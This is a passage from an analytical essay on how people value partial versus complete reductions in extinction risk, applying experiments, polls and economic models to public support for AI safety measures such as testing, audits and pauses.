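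Those surveys also let people offer $50 for any safety measure to show that they cared. When dividing the budget, they couldn't do this because the $100 million wasn't their own and all of it had to go to preventing disasters, so they only had to decide where it would do the most good. The reductions were also whole percentage points instead of a few in 100,000. Joint evaluation probably helped, but the fixed budget and the larger numbers may have helped just as much.

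Elga and colleagues had no group that saw only one risk, so their data can't show whether joint evaluation explains the effect of addressability. To test this, researchers could ask some people how much of the $100 million to spend on a single risk, with the rest going to hospitals, and ask others to divide the money among three risks and hospitals. If addressability strongly affected only the second group's answers, joint evaluation would be the likely explanation.

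An experiment with real money found that people respond too little to differences in risk when they face one risk at a time. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent chance of losing their whole bonus and earning nothing more. Every £0.02 they spent halved the risk in that round.

For a player with £2 to lose, including future earnings, halving a 10 percent risk saves an average of £0.10, halving it again saves £0.05, and a third halving saves £0.025. A fourth would save less than the £0.02 it costs. The player should therefore spend £0.06 on a 10 percent risk, £0.04 on a 5 percent risk and £0.02 on a 2.5 percent risk. Participants spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones, so they lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy. Losing a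 bonus is much less serious than extinction, but this experiment used more realistic probabilities than Elga and colleagues did.

### What changes when the risks are small

A commenter on Elga's forum post objected that humanity's chance of surviving the near future is close to 100 percent. If every risk is below about 10 percent, the other terms in the product are all close to 1, and adding up the reductions nearly identifies the best plan. Elga largely agreed. He calculated that if humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small reduction in the deadlier risk is worth 10 percent more than an equal reduction in the other. With chances of 80 and 99 percent, it is worth about 24 percent more.

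Neglecting baseline survival is therefore a fairly harmless mistake when risks are small, but splitting the budget evenly can still make it considerably less effective. Suppose humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 97 percent chance of surviving another, and the budget could raise the first chance by 2 percentage points or the second by 1. Spending everything on the first risk would raise overall survival by 1.94 points. An even split would raise it by only 1.45 points, about a quarter less.

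This calculation assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first, as it did in the experiments. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The first asteroid telescope finds the objects that are easiest to see, and later telescopes add only the ones it missed. When returns diminish like this, spreading money across several risks is often sensible, so people's habit of doing so may serve them better in real life than it did in the experiments.

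The problems were also abstract, and participants received $3 regardless of their answers. If the risks were named, people might care who was to blame, as they did in Friedman's survey, and give more to preventing bioterrorism than to an asteroid telescope that would save as many lives. Elga and colleagues also want the experiments repeated with policymakers.

They suggest that officials compare complete spending plans, each labeled with its estimated reduction in overall risk, instead of comparing projects one by one. They haven't tested this, but Lewis and colleagues found some support for it in one experiment. When people chose which of two requirements to improve, 64 percent chose the less likely one. When others chose between the two complete lotteries that would result, they split evenly. For extinction, someone would first have to estimate the overall risk under each plan, and specialists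 disagree widely about the probabilities needed to do that.

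## What does this predict about support for partial AI safety measures?

If officials did compare complete plans for preventing extinction, any plan for AI would probably consist of partial measures, which reduce a risk without eliminating it. Outside testers can look for dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, but they may miss some. Incident reporting helps only after something has gone wrong. A licensing agency can reject careless developers, but it can't watch everything that licensed developers do. A limit on model capabilities doesn't remove the danger from models below the limit. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) recommends mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and notes that California already regulates the most advanced models. California's law, in force since January 2026,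 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

Other proposals, such as a permanent ban on superhuman AI or AI with a mathematical proof of its safety, are meant to eliminate the risk. A pause is meant to do something similar while it lasts.

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies how much an AI safety measure lowers the risk of extinction, or a survey of what people would pay for such a measure. Predictions about how the public would respond are therefore inferences, mostly from research on transport safety, pollution and household chemicals.

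### What the health studies predict

Suppose one group of people reads about a measure that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent, and a separate group reads about one that lowers it from 10 to 5 percent. The two groups will probably give their measures similar support, although the second measure reduces the risk by five times as much. In the surveys about bus trips, air bags and air pollution, the amount people offered to pay rose in proportion to the size of the reduction raised to a power between 0.14 and 0.30. At those rates, people would pay only 1.25 to 1.6 times as much for the larger cut. The decision weights of prospect theory can't explain this, because they would make the larger cut worth more than five times as much. The prediction depends on people having trouble with the numbers, doubting them, or offering money to express concern.

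Tests of this prediction could easily mislead if they used large risk reductions. At $10 million per statistical life, lowering a person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $100,000 to her, and lowering it by five points is worth up to $500,000. If researchers ask whether she would accept a $200 tax, she should say yes to both measures, so equal support would be rational. If they ask for the most she would pay, she runs out of money long before $500,000. Much smaller reductions would avoid both problems. A cut from 10 to 9 in 100,000 is worth about $100 and a cut from 10 to 5 in 100,000 about $500, so she should accept a $300 tax for the larger cut but not the smaller one. Researchers could present such a cut as the effect of one small program among many, since few specialists think the total risk from AI is that low.

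A promise to eliminate the risk should gain more support than the size of the reduction warrants, given how much extra shoppers paid for a completely safe insecticide. To test this, researchers could tell everyone that the risk is 5 percent, then offer some people a cut to 0.5 percent and others a cut to zero. If people valued cuts in proportion to their size, the last half point would account for about a tenth of the value they place on eliminating the risk. The effect may be weaker for AI than for insecticide, because many people would doubt a company's claim to have proved its AI safe.

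Insisting on zero risk can also be reasonable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who decides whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, but might give up the technology if the risk could not reach zero. This is because, in the main version of the model, great wealth adds only a limited amount to people's well-being, while extinction takes away everything. If well-being can rise without limit as people get richer, the planner may accept some risk. A voter who rejects partial measures and wants a ban might be reasoning like the planner, so her answer alone wouldn't show that she is biased.

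Showing measures side by side should make people more sensitive to their size, though the bus survey suggests that many would still offer the same amount for a larger measure as for a smaller one. Researchers could test this on AI policy with the method Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* showed pairs of hypothetical regulations to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The regulations differed at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature.

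To turn this into the missing experiment, researchers would need to add a fourth feature, the size of the risk reduction, and a group that sees only one regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg did ask people to rate each regulation individually, but always showed them the regulations in pairs.

### A ten-year delay

The closest existing evidence comes from a survey of 933 Australians. Noetel reports that 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to lower the risk of a catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Unlike most AI polls, the survey specified both a reduction in risk and what people would have to give up for it. But Noetel reports results for only one size of reduction, so we can't tell whether a cut from 5 to 4 percent would have been as popular.

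Even people who respond to the size of a risk reduction might accept a ten-year delay for a much smaller one. Someone who would wait 50 years for a cut of 4.5 percentage points should be willing to wait ten years for a cut of 0.9 points, if she minds each year of delay equally. By that reasoning, over half of Australians should accept the ten-year delay for a cut from 5 to about 4 percent. But it is questionable whether people mind each year equally. A 60-year-old may expect to miss nearly all the benefits of AI with a 30-year delay, so another 20 years would make almost no difference to her.

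Many respondents may also have wanted ten years without more advanced AI for its own sake. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 65 percent of 3,543 Australians agreed with the view in the title, but only 25 percent thought AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. A comparison group that considered the same delay with no reduction in risk would show how much of the 80 percent is due to concern about catastrophe.

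Noetel's respondents were also reluctant to take on a new risk. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1 percent risk would shorten the life of a respondent who expects to live another 40 years by an average of 0.4 years, a fiftieth of what she would gain. She may also care about everyone else's survival, or doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. But the refusals resemble those in the French pill experiment, and people may be treating advanced AI as a new danger that companies are imposing on them.

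Ninety-four percent of respondents also said they wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. Yet most people supported the delay, even though it would leave a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Demanding near-perfect safety evidently doesn't stop people from supporting a measure that falls far short of it.

### Majorities already support partial measures

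American polls also show broad support for partial measures. The table includes results from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) and a Politico poll of 2,064 adults described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The older poll is by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that called for a pause on advanced AI in 2023.

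| Poll | Measure or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What American AI companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict or minimal regulation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
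| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI or keep developing it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three quarters support |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds support |

If people found eliminating the risk far more appealing than reducing it, stopping AI development should be more popular than slowing it. It was less popular in the Quinnipiac poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. This doesn't refute the prediction that people place extra value on reducing a risk to zero, because stopping also has greater downsides, and people may doubt that it would remove the danger if other countries carried on. None of these results shows how much people thought a measure would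 lower the risk.

Support for a pause also depends on which other options a survey offers. It was lowest when people could choose a slowdown instead, and highest when the Future of Life Institute asked about a pause separately. At least a third of the institute's respondents must have supported both the pause and slow, regulated development, since the two shares add up to well over 100 percent. If a campaign cites one of these figures as the level of support for a pause, that figure partly reflects which question was asked.

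Respondents may not have seen slower development as a drawback, either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans held that view and 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Most people would therefore give up little they value by accepting a rule that slows AI down. To learn how much they value safety, researchers would have to ask about a cost they dislike, such as a tax or more expensive medical care.

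People's insensitivity to the size of a risk reduction can raise support for a small measure as easily as it lowers support for a large one. The 86 percent who support independent standards didn't learn whether those standards would be strict or lax, so a government could adopt lax ones and still claim to have done what the public wants. If people would pay almost as much to cut a risk from 10 percent to 9 percent as to cut it to 5 percent, the weaker measure would get almost as much support as the stronger one while providing a fifth of the benefit.

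This becomes harmful when stronger measures cost more. Suppose the weaker measure costs each household $10 a year, while the stronger one costs $20 and does five times as much good. A household that would pay at most $12 for the weaker measure would pay at most about $19 for the stronger one, even at the top of the range from the health studies. It would therefore accept the weaker measure and reject the stronger one, even though the stronger one does more good per dollar.

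### Does fear of extinction drive support?

Some of the support for AI regulation comes from people who aren't worried about extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while 86 percent supported the safety standards. Even if everyone who was concerned supported the standards, at least 13 percent of respondents must have supported them without being concerned, which is about half of those who weren't concerned.

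Conversely, many people who expect extinction don't treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to make humanity go extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2 percent did both, because the other 25 percent who thought extinction was likely did not name AI. Most of the voters who named AI must therefore have had other reasons. The title somewhat overstates the result, because a person can care a great deal about an issue and still rank two others above it.

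The poll predates the public warnings in September, when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. In the Politico poll that month, 17 percent said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. About half thought the industry leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. The two polls' questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed.

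Older surveys also suggest that people can support action without expecting disaster. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more urgent, and 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans that year how likely AI was to cause extinction, the average answer was 26 percent, but the most common was close to 1 percent. Some people who agreed with the statement probably thought extinction was very unlikely.

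Worry does seem to increase support for safety measures somewhat. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, and 58 percent supported a pause. Among Donald Trump's voters, the figures were 60 and 44 percent. But these groups also differ in many other ways, including their views on regulation.

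*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when estimates rise. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard University talk in March 2026, before and after Soares argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, though the average rose by only 6 percentage points. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

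These people had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent already agreed with the priority statement to some degree. They also answered the same questions about an hour apart, so they may have felt pressure to show that the speaker had persuaded them. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. An hour of argument can evidently change what interested people say about the risk, but the researchers didn't ask whether anyone would support a particular measure or pay for it.

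Warning of extinction also seems to be a poor way to rouse the general public. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of 15 rounds, each participant saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked no higher than fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

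The method only ranks messages against one another, and the study had no comparison group that saw no message, so even the lowest-ranked message could have persuaded people. The messages also weren't tied to any particular safety measure, so the result doesn't show that mentioning extinction would reduce support for, say, mandatory testing. But it suggests that harms people can picture are more persuasive than extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents doing so by themselves.

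A safety measure may therefore gain more support by addressing visible harms than by further reducing the risk of extinction. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. After an admittedly rough survey of 300 Americans, Existential Risk Observatory judged that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

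Only 24 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 23 percent of Noetel's respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. This distrust could increase support for outside testing. It could also make people less sensitive to the stated reduction in risk, because they may not believe a company that says its testing has halved the risk. Experiments should therefore vary who reports the reduction.

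It is less clear whether distrust leads people to support regulation. Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either technology companies or government. Noetel reports that nine in ten Australians said safeguards such as testing and audits would increase their trust, but people don't always predict accurately what would change their minds.

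### What economists recommend paying

No one has asked the public to pay as much as economists say AI safety could be worth. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of American output. In the survey about an early warning system for epidemics, the median European household offered €120 a year. The goods and the countries differ, but nothing in the survey suggests that a typical household would willingly pay thousands a year.

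Jones treats AI safety as a partial measure. In his main example, the risk is 1 percent and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of output in total. The remaining risk would be

$$1\% - 0.5\% \times \left(1 - 0.5^{1.58}\right) \approx 0.67\%$$

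This plan costs far too much by Jones's own standard. It would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes safety look ten times as valuable relative to its cost. With matching units, the first dollars spent in this example would each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. If the risk were 5 percent, the lower of the two medians he cites from a survey of AI researchers, they would each buy about $2 worth.

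This casts doubt on his conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of output a year is worthwhile in most scenarios. The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the model, but a measure that removes only a twentieth of the risk is worth about $5,000. Whether such a measure is worth its cost then depends heavily on the size of the risk and how well the measure works.

Jones also points out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of output in 2020, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. People can evidently accept large costs to reduce a risk of death even if they don't eliminate it. But they could see COVID-19 killing people around them, and staying at home protected the person who did it, neither of which is true of a tax to fund AI testing.

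Persuading people that AI could kill everyone might even backfire. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient, because they are less likely to be around to enjoy anything they save or build. Having children partly makes up for a person's own mortality, since the children can enjoy what their parents leave behind, but nothing makes up for extinction. Preventing extinction is itself an investment in the future, so the paper concludes that people have less incentive to prevent it as the danger grows.

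In the simplest version of their model, humanity faces the same chance of extinction *M* every year, and a family of constant size cares equally about all its generations. The expected value of the family's future is proportional to 1/*M*. Halving an annual risk of 1 percent raises that value from 100 to 200 years of present life, while halving a risk of 10 percent raises it only from 10 to 20.

This leaves out every other reason people have for discounting the future, and adding one changes the conclusion. Suppose people also discount each year by 2 percent because they are impatient. Halving the annual risk of extinction then adds about 1 year of present life if the risk is 0.1 percent, 7 if it is 1 percent, 9 if it is 3 percent and 6 if it is 10 percent. The incentive to halve the risk rises until the annual risk reaches about 3 percent, which would make extinction nearly certain within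 a century. The median American estimate of 5 percent per century is about 0.05 percent a year, far below that level, so most people who raised their estimates should become more willing to pay.

Real people may be even less affected, because they are already far more impatient than this. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33 percent a year, so an extra tenth of a percent would hardly be noticeable. Their argument is theoretical, and they didn't test whether people who hear about extinction risk become less patient. Despair seems a more likely way for warnings to backfire, since someone who thinks disaster is unavoidable has no reason to pay for testing or audits that would only make it slightly less likely.
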